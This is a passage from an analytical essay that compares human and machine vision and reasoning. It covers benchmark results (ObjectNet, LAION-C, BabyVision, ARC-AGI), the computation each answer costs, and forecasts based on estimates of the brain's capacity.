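| L | 320 million | 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 84.7% | 74.3% | 89.0% | 35.3% |
| G | 1.9 billion | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 88.2% | 79.0% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

On the 113 shared kinds, the first tenfold increase in computation adds 13 points and the second adds 3.5. If each further tenfold increase also added 3.5 points, reaching 95 per cent would take roughly another hundredfold increase, to 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per picture.

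As with DINOv3 and its students, this isn't a fair estimate of what the task requires, because training matters as much as size. An earlier network called EVA 18B has 17.5 billion parameters and uses about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per picture, yet it scored 82.2 per cent. Version L scored higher with a twentieth of the computation. Better training also takes computation, and version G went through 86 billion pictures, counting repeats, about 20 times as many as DINOv3.

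### Distorted pictures

Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures. In 2018 people were far ahead, but by 2021 the best networks had closed much of the gap. The newer networks may have improved because they were trained on billions of web pictures, many of them already blurred or noisy.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that hardly occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Each distortion has five strengths, and at the strongest, either people or a standard network can only guess. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students sorted pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, over 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and earned a bonus for doing well.

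The best models matched or beat the best person in almost every test. People did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Models were far better at recognising objects behind stickers or geometric shapes, or under a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The checkerboard result is surprising because the human visual system is supposed to be good at adapting to local lighting.

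Familiarity with the distortions made a model much more accurate without increasing its computation per picture. Li and colleagues took a vision transformer that uses roughly 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per picture and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with these same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57 to 88 per cent.

### Changes designed to fool a network

An attacker who knows how a network works can calculate changes to an image's pixels that alter the network's answer but that a person barely notices. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) includes a test in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. On one group of pictures, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary vision transformer from 99.0 to 20.5 per cent, but reduced that of a version trained to resist such attacks only from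 98.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Both versions use the ViT-B/16 design, which takes 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to process a small picture, so resistance to attack did not increase the computation needed to run the network. It did reduce accuracy on a second group of unaltered pictures, from 79.9 per cent to 70.9. Training also takes more computation, because the program has to construct an attack on each picture before learning from it. If the attack takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much.

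ImageNet-A is a milder adversarial test. Its photographs are unaltered, but its makers chose them because an older network got them wrong. Version G of the Perception Encoder now gets 92.6 per cent of them right. Choosing pictures this way can also select mislabelled ones, because a network that identifies a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the labels in another such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. A network that scored far above 64 per cent there would probably be reproducing the labelling errors.

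### Making the same mistakes as people

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers got right or both got wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected from their accuracies alone, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if they are right with probabilities p and q. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

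The old ImageNet experiment provides enough data to calculate κ. The first annotator and the winning 2014 program were both right or both wrong on 92.1 per cent of the 1,500 pictures, against 88.8 per cent expected by chance, so κ is 0.30. The two annotators both labelled 204 of the pictures. They were both right on 174 and both wrong on 5, which gives a κ of 0.23. By this measure, the program resembled the first annotator at least as much as the second annotator did. However, five shared errors are very few, and two of those pictures probably had wrong labels.

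On LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Geirhos and colleagues had found the same range in 2021 for older models and other pictures, so several years of rising accuracy hadn't made the models' mistakes more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on how they group shapes and reports that the more accurate models were less like people. But people don't always agree with one another either, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that they share far fewer of their wrong answers when the distortion is severe.

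Nobody can say how many FLOPs this criterion requires, because larger networks haven't reliably met it. It also seems too strict for a machine that only has to see, but it matters for estimates based on a task share. If a network and a person fail on different pictures, they probably process them differently, and the network's operation count is weaker evidence about the brain.

### A glance or a longer look

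In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and then replaced it with a meaningless pattern, a technique called backward masking. The pattern stops the brain from continuing to work from a fresh afterimage. It also seems to interrupt recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. During roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals mostly travel forwards, much as they do in a feedforward network.

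In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how much the time limit matters. They rendered 51 objects upright and in odd rotations, without backgrounds, and had 24 people choose between two names for each picture.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
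| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The vision networks did about as well as people who had 40 milliseconds to look, but scored 32 points lower than people who could look for as long as they liked, who took 2 seconds on average. The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network had already got nearly half of the rotated pictures wrong. On the rest, the best of the five networks scored 82 per cent, and people still scored nearly 100.

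Even people who saw the images only briefly made different mistakes from the networks. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people saw the overall shape. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which looks like a lampshade when shown for 40 milliseconds, but the networks recognised it from the pattern on its body.

Kohitij Kar and colleagues found direct evidence in monkeys that recognizing objects in hard pictures depends on later neural activity. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the stream that processes shapes and objects, and compared pictures on which feedforward networks did worse than primates with pictures on which both did equally well. The neurons' activity was enough to identify the object about 30 milliseconds later for the first group than for the second. Ordinary feedforward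 networks predicted this late activity poorly, but very deep networks and shallower recurrent ones did better. Extra layers may therefore partly substitute for extra time, as they did in Linsley and colleagues' line-tracing test.

Standard tests contain few pictures that need a longer look. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a mask. Participants then picked one of 50 categories. The researchers measured a picture's difficulty by the shortest viewing time at which most participants were right. Nearly 90 per cent of the score on these tests came from pictures that people find easy. The two tests were about equally hard for people, although ObjectNet is much harder for networks.

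Most networks did far worse on the pictures that took people longer, and smaller changes to the pixels could fool a network on those pictures. People in the laboratory got nearly all of even the hardest pictures right when they had 10 seconds. Versions of CLIP held up best among the models. Like the Perception Encoder, they learned from pictures with captions.

Ten seconds also gives people time to move their eyes and check a guess, which some tasks require. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions of this kind, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6 per cent, and 2.4 per cent without seeing the pictures. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model, scored 92.6 per cent on 24 other visual tasks, including jigsaws and folding, and 80.6 per cent on versions made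 to differ from the main set. Because the two papers use different tasks, these scores don't show how far the gap in the first test has closed.

### Naming more kinds of thing

A thousand categories is a small number compared with the more than 20,000 in the full ImageNet collection. On ObjectNet, the Perception Encoder's best score drops from 88.2 to 79.0 per cent when the number of categories rises from 113 to 313.

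Longer lists of names add almost no computation when the network runs. Version G summarises a picture in 1,280 numbers and compares them with 1,280 numbers for each name. Comparing a picture with 20,000 names takes about 50 million FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the network has already used on the picture. Learning what 20,000 things look like is the hard part, because it requires data, as well as parameters to store the result.

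Fine distinctions are also where machines most easily outdo ordinary people. Version G chose the right name for 41.1 per cent of pictures from a list of 2,101 species, where guessing would give 0.05 per cent. It got 96.9 per cent on a standard test of cat and dog breeds. Neither test has a human score for comparison, but the ImageNet annotators needed minutes for such pictures even with examples in front of them. A birdwatcher would do better than most people on birds, but perhaps not on beetles. A claim of human-level naming therefore needs to specify whether the comparison is with an average adult, an expert in one group, or a panel of experts covering all groups.

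The table lists the results by criterion. A blank means that no comparable figure is available. Most commercial models have a blank for computation because their makers don't publish it.

| Criterion | Human result | Best machine result | FLOP per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error with five guesses | 5.1% (one person, about a minute each) | 1.47% | 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| ObjectNet, 113 kinds | about 95% (seven people) | 88.2% | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
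| New distortions (LAION-C) | | level with or above the best person on most | |
| Small adversarial changes | | 89.6% | 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Error consistency with people (LAION-C) | | 0.4 | |
| Rotated objects, two choices | 69.8% in 40 milliseconds, 98.9% without a limit | 97.7% | |
| Questions that need repeated looking | 96.1% (three people) | 10.6% | |
| Naming 2,101 species | | 41.1% | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

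## Visual puzzles that children find easy, and what models spend on them

Object-naming tests leave out many visual tasks that people can do, such as following a tangled line to its end or counting a stack of blocks. Children learn these tasks early, but the best multimodal models of January 2026 failed at most of them. By July, models that could write and run short programs came close to adults' scores. They also used far more computation on a puzzle than a vision network uses on a photograph, nearly all of it to write text.

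### From pixels to tokens

A multimodal model has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, processes the picture's patches. The model often merges neighbouring patches, then passes them to the language model as tokens, along with the question's tokens. The language model generates its reasoning and answer one token at a time. It can attend to the picture's tokens at every step, but it records its intermediate results mostly as text.

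If a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 2,048 tokens, each token covers 512 pixels, or a square about 23 pixels wide. The tip of a clock's 100-pixel minute hand moves about 10 pixels per minute, so to tell 7:20 from 7:21, a model has to detect a shift of less than half the width of a token.

A token has room for such detail. According to the specifications published by the Chinese developer Kimi, the language model in its large model K3 works with 7,168 numbers per token, while 512 colour pixels have only 1,536 values. Which details are lost depends on what the encoder has learned to keep. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing striped patterns to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The model's first stage clearly distinguished a pattern from the same pattern with black and white swapped, even when more than two pairs of stripes fell within one token. By the time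 the tokens reached the language model, the two patterns were almost indistinguishable.

The model loses more detail when it puts what it sees into words. Picking out one pixel among a million takes 20 bits of information. "Near the top left" narrows a position to perhaps a ninth of the picture, which is about 3 bits. A pair of coordinates would hold all 20 bits, but the model first has to read them accurately off the picture. Curves are even harder to describe, because "goes down and bends left" fits many lines. Where two lines cross, the same words may fit both paths out of the crossing.

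### Tests based on children's puzzles

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of 22 types for *Baby Vision*. They started with about 100 pictures modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development, searched the internet for similar ones, and wrote a question for each picture. Two experts had to agree on every answer. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1 per cent. The best of the 11 main models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4 per cent.

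| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Metro Map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins. A model that takes the right branch at 90 per cent of crossings will get through ten without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time.

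The claim that children find these puzzles easy is based on a shorter test. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children, with 20 children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models did worse than the average three-year-old. Some types of puzzle in the full test aren't easy even for adults, who correctly answered only 77.8 per cent of the questions about unfolding a cube and 80 per cent of those about finding two identical figures.

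*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 500 multiple-choice questions, including mazes, jigsaws, hidden figures and clocks. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 averaged 67.3. Only three children took part, so their average could easily be off by a few points, but it is very unlikely to be off by 28. The models were weakest on tasks that required tracking, where GPT-5 scored 48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51, compared with 96 for the children. *KidVis* suggests that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines.

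The team also argues that larger models aren't reliably better at basic perception, partly because a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 36.3 while one with 8 billion scored 38.6. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the larger model appears to be the version that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it does less computation on each token than the smaller model.

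Clocks, like lines, are hard for models because the answer depends on exact positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a score of 50.1 per cent for the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, and the web version, *Technical Performance*, gives 50.6. Either score is far better than guessing, since a clock can show 720 different times to the minute, but poor for a model of the same generation as one that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wang and colleagues noticed that models reading clocks use descriptions such as "pointing near 7", which could mean any of several minutes.

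### Seeing, knowing and using what was seen

A wrong answer about a picture can have several causes. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated them for factual questions, such as which country a building is in or where an insect lives. When a model answers wrongly, they test whether it recognises the thing in the picture, which requires saying yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passes, they repeat the question with the name included. A right answer then means that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while a wrong one suggests that it didn't know.

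In one example, a model mistook a palace in the Chinese city of Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing. In another, it recognised a pale tussock moth but placed it in North America, although the species lives in Europe and Asia. Both kinds of failure occurred in all four models, which had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Matching the remedy to the predicted cause, for example by supplying the name or the missing fact, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points.

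These questions require much more knowledge than a maze does, so the results don't apply directly to children's puzzles, but the method could. To find out why a model miscounts a stack of blocks, one could tell it the height of every column and ask for the total. If it then answers correctly, the error was in seeing the blocks.

Knowing what something usually looks like can also make it harder to see what is there. When Wang and colleagues showed models animals with the wrong number of legs, such as a cat with five, the models often gave the normal number. A child who has just learned to count might do better because their expectations are weaker.

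Zhan and colleagues found that the Qwen model can miscount objects in a picture even when it has the knowledge it needs and apparently takes in the picture. They drew between 6 and 20 objects in a strip ten tokens wide and asked the model to count them. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time with 6 or 8 objects, but only 27 per cent of the time with 10, and never with 12 or more. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same image tokens gave the right number for every test strip, so the tokens contained enough information to tell the strips apart, but the language model couldn't turn it into a count. The classifier did have an easier job, since it only had to choose among seven possible numbers, and it may have judged how crowded the strip was instead of counting.

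### How quickly scores rose

In July, Kimi (2026) reported that its new K3 model scored 85.7 per cent on BabyVision when using Python, a programming language. It also reported scores of 90.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both with Python. Kimi had no obvious reason to overstate its rivals' scores. Fable 5 scored 3.6 points below the adults, a difference of about 14 puzzles. Six months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2 without tools.

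Scores without tools also rose, but by less. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, scores 65.7 per cent without code and 85.6 per cent when it can run code. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, has the same number of parameters but scored 28.9 per cent without code, so the improvement must have come from training, design changes or longer reasoning. The newer model's score without code is still 28 points below the adult score.

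Chen and colleagues published their puzzles in January, so later models may have been trained on them or on similar ones. Memorised answers can't fully explain the later models' scores, though, because enlarging the pictures also raises scores a great deal, and it would help little if a model were only repeating memorised answers. Zhan and colleagues measured how fine the detail in each picture was and enlarged the picture accordingly, spreading the detail over more tokens. Enlarging adds no information, and the models used no tools in this test, but K3's score on BabyVision still rose from 55.1 to 74.1 per cent, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's from 47.2 to 70.9.

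Choosing the right size for each picture works better than using more tokens for every picture. Averaged over five visual tests, K3 scored 82.0 when the size was adapted to each picture, 78.7 when each picture took up about 2,048 tokens, and 73.6 when each took up 5,120.

### What image tools do

The simplest tool is cropping. The model chooses a region, a program enlarges it, and the model receives it as a new image with its own tokens. This resembles moving the eyes to look at something with the fovea. Some systems also offer more specialised programs, such as those that the agent in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) can use to detect objects, outline them or estimate their distance.

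A crop makes details clearer but removes their surroundings. Zhan and colleagues tested this with 50 BabyVision pictures by asking the Qwen model to find an enlarged detail in the complete scene. The model succeeded 72 per cent of the time when it received the crop and the whole picture together, but only 40 to 58 per cent when it received an enlarged crop alone. Combining their resizing method with crops always accompanied by the whole picture raised K3's BabyVision score to 80.8 per cent, 6.7 points higher than with resizing alone.

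Python gives a model a different kind of tool, because a program can work with pixels directly. It can select every pixel of a certain colour, group neighbouring ones into shapes, measure the shapes and follow a line from one pixel to the next. It returns exact numbers, which the model can use in its text without losing information.

*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own, on 500 visual puzzles designed for video generators. For each puzzle, the agent had to write a program that drew a short video of the solution. One puzzle showed three circles of increasing size, and the agent had to choose the next one from a set of options. Claude's program measured the circles' widths as 21, 39 and 57 pixels, worked out that each was 18 pixels wider than the last, and looked for an option 75 pixels wide.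 OpenAI's Codex picked the same circle while working on the puzzle, and its program only highlighted that circle's position.

To tell these two approaches apart, Luo and colleagues ran each program again on another puzzle of the same type. On perception tasks, 67 per cent of the programs computed their answer from the new picture, as Claude's would have done. In those cases, an ordinary program did much of the low-level perception, and the model worked out what to measure. This approach would be less successful with photographs, because the puzzles had flat colours and exact shapes. A program that selects orange pixels is of little use for finding a ginger cat on a brown sofa.

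### Is language the bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues think all these failures have one main cause, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. They say models translate pictures into something like language before reasoning about them, and lose whatever language can't express. In an experiment that supports this, they trained a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles by rewarding correct answers, which mainly encourages longer and better organised reasoning in text. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score for tracking lines, probably the task that depends least on words, fell slightly from 10.8 to 9.6.

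But models that answer in images instead of words don't do better. Chen and colleagues also asked image generators to draw the solutions to 280 of the puzzles. The best one got 18.3 per cent right, and none of the three solved any mazes or correctly traced a line in the "Connect the Lines" puzzles. In Luo and colleagues' test, the best video generator scored 0.49 out of 1 on perception, while the three leading coding agents scored 0.93 to 0.96. Code is closer to language than pictures are, yet it worked much better, presumably because it can express positions exactly.

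The gains from enlarging pictures also suggest that much of the loss happens before the model writes any words. K3 solved 19 per cent more of the puzzles with enlarged pictures, although the language model reasoned in text as before. Vague descriptions probably cause errors, especially at crossings, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that the quality of the image tokens matters at least as much.

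### The computation in one answer

Like a vision network processing patches, a language model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the computation in an answer is roughly:

FLOP = tokens × 2 × active parameters

Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi reports that K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba reports that its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, activates 95 billion of 2.4 trillion. Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its 27 billion. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which increases as the text gets longer.

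The number of tokens is harder to establish because developers rarely publish it for a particular test. Zhan and colleagues do report that K3 took an average of 248 seconds per question on their five visual tests, without tools and at its highest reasoning setting. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, that would be about 12,000 tokens. A long answer might take 50,000, but most probably take fewer. Raising the limit on K3's output from about 32,000 tokens to 131,000 hardly changed its BabyVision score.

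| Model | FLOP per token | 12,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| K3 | 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

At Kimi's price of $15 per million output tokens, K3's answer to one puzzle would cost 18 cents if it used 12,000 tokens and 75 cents if it used 50,000.

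Encoding the picture accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of this computation. K3's vision encoder has 401 million parameters. If each of 2,048 image tokens combines four patches, encoding takes about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, slightly more than SAM 3 uses on a photograph. Passing those tokens through the language model takes another 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, and writing 12,000 tokens of text takes about six times that.

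Extra reasoning improves the answers, but some models gain more than others. With Zhan and colleagues' full method, K3 scored 58.1 per cent on BabyVision at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.8 at its highest, a gain of 22.7 points. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gained 8.7 points, from 69.1 to 77.8.

Running a program takes far less computation than having a model write it. A short program that traces dashed lines needs a few million operations, while K3 uses about 200 billion to write a single token, so writing a 1,000-token program would take about 200 trillion. A program that takes its own measurements from the picture could be reused on other puzzles of the same type for a few million operations each. Luo and colleagues' agents couldn't reuse programs this way because they had to start afresh on every puzzle.

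Models that do equally well can also use very different amounts of computation. In Luo and colleagues' test, the overall scores of Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI were within 0.03 of one another, but Claude Code took in about four times as many tokens as Codex, and Gemini CLI about twelve times as many. These ratios are approximate because the three models divide text into tokens differently. Still, one model's token count would be a misleading measure of the computation a puzzle requires.

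### Comparing the cost with a person's

If an adult solves one of these puzzles in ten seconds, the visual areas would use between 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, based on the component-count range of 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. K3's 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is inside this range, as is the figure for the much smaller Qwen model. The estimates therefore can't show whether the person or the machine uses more computation.

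The ten seconds are a guess, but a more realistic figure wouldn't change the conclusion. The children in Chen and colleagues' study had one 45-minute lesson for 20 puzzles, an average of at most 135 seconds per puzzle. Using 135 seconds would raise the estimate for the visual areas to between 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Counting only those areas also slightly favors the person, because K3's total includes its reasoning while the person's leaves out the rest of the brain. The whole brain would use between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in ten seconds.

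The difference in time is clearer. An H100 chip running at full speed could perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP in two and a half seconds, but K3 took more than four minutes per question. K3 has to finish each token before starting the next, and it can't make up for this by using more chips the way the brain uses many neurons at once.

### Do tokens track human thinking time?

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the time people needed to solve problems with the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote. Problems that took people longer also took the model more tokens, both within each of seven kinds of task and between them. Arithmetic was among the tasks that took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the coloured-grid puzzles known as ARC took the most of both.

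The study covered reasoning, so its result may not extend to perception. Even an ARC grid can be written out as rows of digits without losing information, which isn't true of a tangled line or a clock. A correlation also doesn't measure total computation. It would be just as strong if a model used a thousand times as many operations as the brain on every problem.

Within one kind of visual puzzle, the examples that take people longer may well take models more tokens too. Longer lines take people longer to trace, and a model that describes the route in words needs more words for them. This relationship seems less likely to hold across different kinds of puzzle. A person can often spot the one odd shape among forty at a glance, while a model that compares the shapes in text has to go through them one by one. The model would write thousands of tokens for this task, which takes the person a second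 or two, but it might write no more for a logic puzzle that takes the person a minute.

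## What a claim of parity with human cognition must show

Parity on a single task is fairly easy to check. Parity with human cognition in general is a much bigger claim, and people often argue about it with one of four inferences:

1. A machine has as many FLOP/s as the brain, so it can match human cognition.
2. A machine matches people on a perceptual task with little computation, so the brain's capacity is modest.
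3. A machine fails a task that toddlers pass, so it lacks general intelligence.
4. A machine passes only by spending heavily or using tools, so it lacks the ability people have.

All four depend on premises that people rarely state. The ARC puzzles are a good way to examine those premises because the organisers publish costs as well as scores.

### What the ARC puzzles test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the puzzles in 2019 and later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples such as moving objects as if they were falling or removing everything except the largest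 structure.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, originally capped at 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent. The score doesn't account for how long the player thinks between actions.

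These puzzles are only partly perceptual. A person has to see separate coloured cells as one shape, but finding the rule takes reasoning. Each grid also contains little information, at most about 3,000 bits, because it has no more than 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A model can receive the grid as text, without the ambiguity of a photograph.

Models' early failures at ARC-AGI-3 were mostly due to poor reasoning too. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that to copy the target picture, it had to line up the container before pouring.

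ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the puzzles is true of people collectively. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an average of nine or ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and a puzzle qualified only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. On ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles, while 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation set. A model that scores 80 per cent can therefore be above or below "human level", depending on which people it is compared with.

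At launch, the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could distort this figure. The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put the average human tester at 48 per cent. Someone who completes every level but needs 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about the same. Even well-informed readers can misunderstand these scores. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 per cent, and took that model's 7.8 per cent to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten.

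### What the scores cost

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to come close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results on 100 semi-private puzzles. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 per cent at $4,560 per puzzle and took almost 14 minutes on each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Only the cheaper result qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit.

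The dollar amounts are a poor measure of computation. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. This version of o3 had no public price, so ARC Prize based its estimates on the price of one OpenAI model and later on the price of another. The number of tokens didn't change. The larger run used about 57 million per puzzle, 170 times as many as the smaller one.

Prices then fell quickly. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model, released in July 2026, scored 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per puzzle. This is slightly better than o3's best result on semi-private puzzles, at about 1/230,000 of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 61.4 per cent at four cents per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the winner of its 2025 contest had scored 24 per cent at 20 cents.

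By November 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows. But the ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores with the standard harness:

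| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best score | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model is first with the adapter, and Anthropic's is first without it.

### Enough FLOP/s for a mind

Inferring parity from hardware requires assuming that the estimate of the brain's capacity is about right, that memory and communication don't limit the machine, and that somebody has suitable software. Carlsmith's estimate addresses only the first assumption, because he took the right software as given.

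Forecasters have used brain estimates anyway, because trends in hardware are much easier to extrapolate than trends in ideas. In 1998, Moravec predicted that computers with the brain's capacity, which he put at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, would be cheap in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware, since a $1,600 gaming graphics card released in 2022 performs around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. He expected the software to keep up, because AI programs had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers.

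Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more elaborate forecast in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra used Carlsmith's work to guess how much computation a model would need to run in order to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, then estimated the computation needed to train it. One low estimate was about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly what a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest was about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Cotra then projected when somebody could afford such a training run. The median was about 2050, which Cotra later revised to about 2040.

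A forecast of this kind depends much more on how efficiently machines learn than on the brain's exact capacity. Suppose that the largest affordable training run grows fourfold every year, and that the training requirement is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s. If the brain estimate is ten times too low, the forecast is less than two years too early. Raising the estimate from the bottom to the top of the component-count range, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, delays the date by less than seven years. But assuming that training takes as much computation as all of evolution, rather than one childhood, delays it by 28 years.

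The best argument for the inference is that plentiful hardware makes the software easier to find. Researchers can try more ideas, and a neural network can learn a program that nobody knows how to write. Object recognition developed this way once graphics processors were fast enough. This is a good reason to expect abilities to follow hardware eventually, but it is weak evidence of what a particular machine can do now.

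Scores can rise sharply without better hardware, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in spring 2026 at a cost of about $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 with the adapter. Chips didn't become a hundred times faster in those few months, so most of the improvement must have come from better training and better software around the model.

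### A cheap program as evidence about the brain

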